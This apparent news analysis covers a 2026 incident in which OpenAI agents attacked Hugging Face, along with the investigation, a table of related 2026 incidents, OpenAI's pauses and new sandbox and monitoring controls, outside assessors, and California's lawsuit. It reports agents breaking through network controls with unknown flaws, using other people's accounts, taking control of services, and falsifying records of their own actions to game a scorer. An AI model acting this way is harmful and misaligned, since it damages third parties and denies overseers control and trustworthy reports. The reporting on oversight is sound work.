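A habit of maximising the score explains most of this behaviour. The instructions said that agents could use only the intended flaw and would fail if they did anything else, so misunderstanding explains little of it. It is harder to explain why agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own attempt but would give the group useful information. Many had little to lose, because they were nearly out of time or believed the scorer would reject them. Wijk and colleagues also saw a general inclination to help other agents. One researcher suggested that training in cooperation could have caused it, but the team did not test this. Explaining the agents' behaviour does not require assuming that they had a goal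 such as staying in operation.

The investigation had serious limits. It lasted six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' view of events, and the investigators could not rule out that some of them had lied. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, though the cases found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer.

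The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so no one has independently checked OpenAI's explanation of this. METR wants outside researchers to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

### Open doors and broken barriers

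Agents also attacked targets other than Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of admissions after the Hugging Face attack, including one about an Australian government website. The table compares that attack with other cases from 2026.

| Developer | Date | Setting | What the agents reached | Who found or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26 May | Research run with controlled internet access | Hugging Face, using other people's accounts | OpenAI |
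| OpenAI | June | Development or testing | Non-public data on Australian government websites | California's complaint |
| OpenAI | 26 June to 5 July | ExploitGym | Administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 9 to 13 July | ExploitGym | A customer's application on the cloud service Modal, and an account on another service | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 11 to 13 July | ExploitGym | Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face |
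| OpenAI | 19 July | Security tests | Parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Tests with internet access left on by mistake | Three outside organisations | Anthropic |

In the Anthropic cases, Claude had no working barrier to break. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation, so it may sometimes have been following its instructions as it understood them. The obvious remedy is to check the connection before the test starts.

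In July, OpenAI's network controls did block its agents' direct attempts to connect, and the agents got through by exploiting flaws that even the maker of the shared software had not known about. This is stronger evidence of what the agents could do and were willing to do. But these controls were not a sound barrier, because agents had already got through the same service in May and taken control of it in June.

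The case of 26 May falls between these two. The experiment deliberately gave the agents some internet access, but nobody had given them permission to use other people's accounts. A network barrier can't prevent this kind of overstepping if the task requires the network.

### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and of models derived from it. Later in the year it paused other training, then resumed it, and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

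A pause prevents further incidents while it lasts, but a model later trained on the same rewards could learn the same behaviour. OpenAI therefore plans to penalise misbehaviour during training and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene in a run. It is also extending automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning, aiming to cover all work in which a model can use tools.

It now requires high-risk model code to run in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network controls and no route to the open internet. The benefit depends on the layers being independent. Three independent barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only one time in a thousand. If they share a component, a single flaw can defeat them all, as happened in July.

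### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations that work on alignment, which means whether models do what their developers intend.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with OpenAI choosing which staff they may interview |
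| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors may investigate. The article discloses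 that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The July investigation gives the critics some support. Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. On their third visit they received 1,196 that a simple search had found. Each return visit led them to revise their report substantially. Assessors who can see only approved material may not know what else to request.

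According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least learn that information is missing.

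### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI signed those agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. A coalition of 15 states had already demanded answers about the attack, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

The state alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about and of answering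 subpoenas mostly with public information.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 cases are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could range from an agent reaching a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face, so the number alone is a poor measure of the harm done, though it does make it harder to treat the July incident as an isolated accident.

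Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. One of the outside investigators used the same phrase in a personal article for Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI's own timeline helps the state's case. OpenAI found its agents in control of an internal service on 5 July, so it had reason to expect more trouble when it restarted the tests two days later, though not necessarily an attack by 700 agents on another company.

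In a response quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". It points to its technical report, the independent investigation and its stronger safeguards, and says it will keep working with the attorney general. Similar failures at other companies are relevant to whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, but they don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

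California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, although it could count violations differently. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies matter more than the penalties. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.
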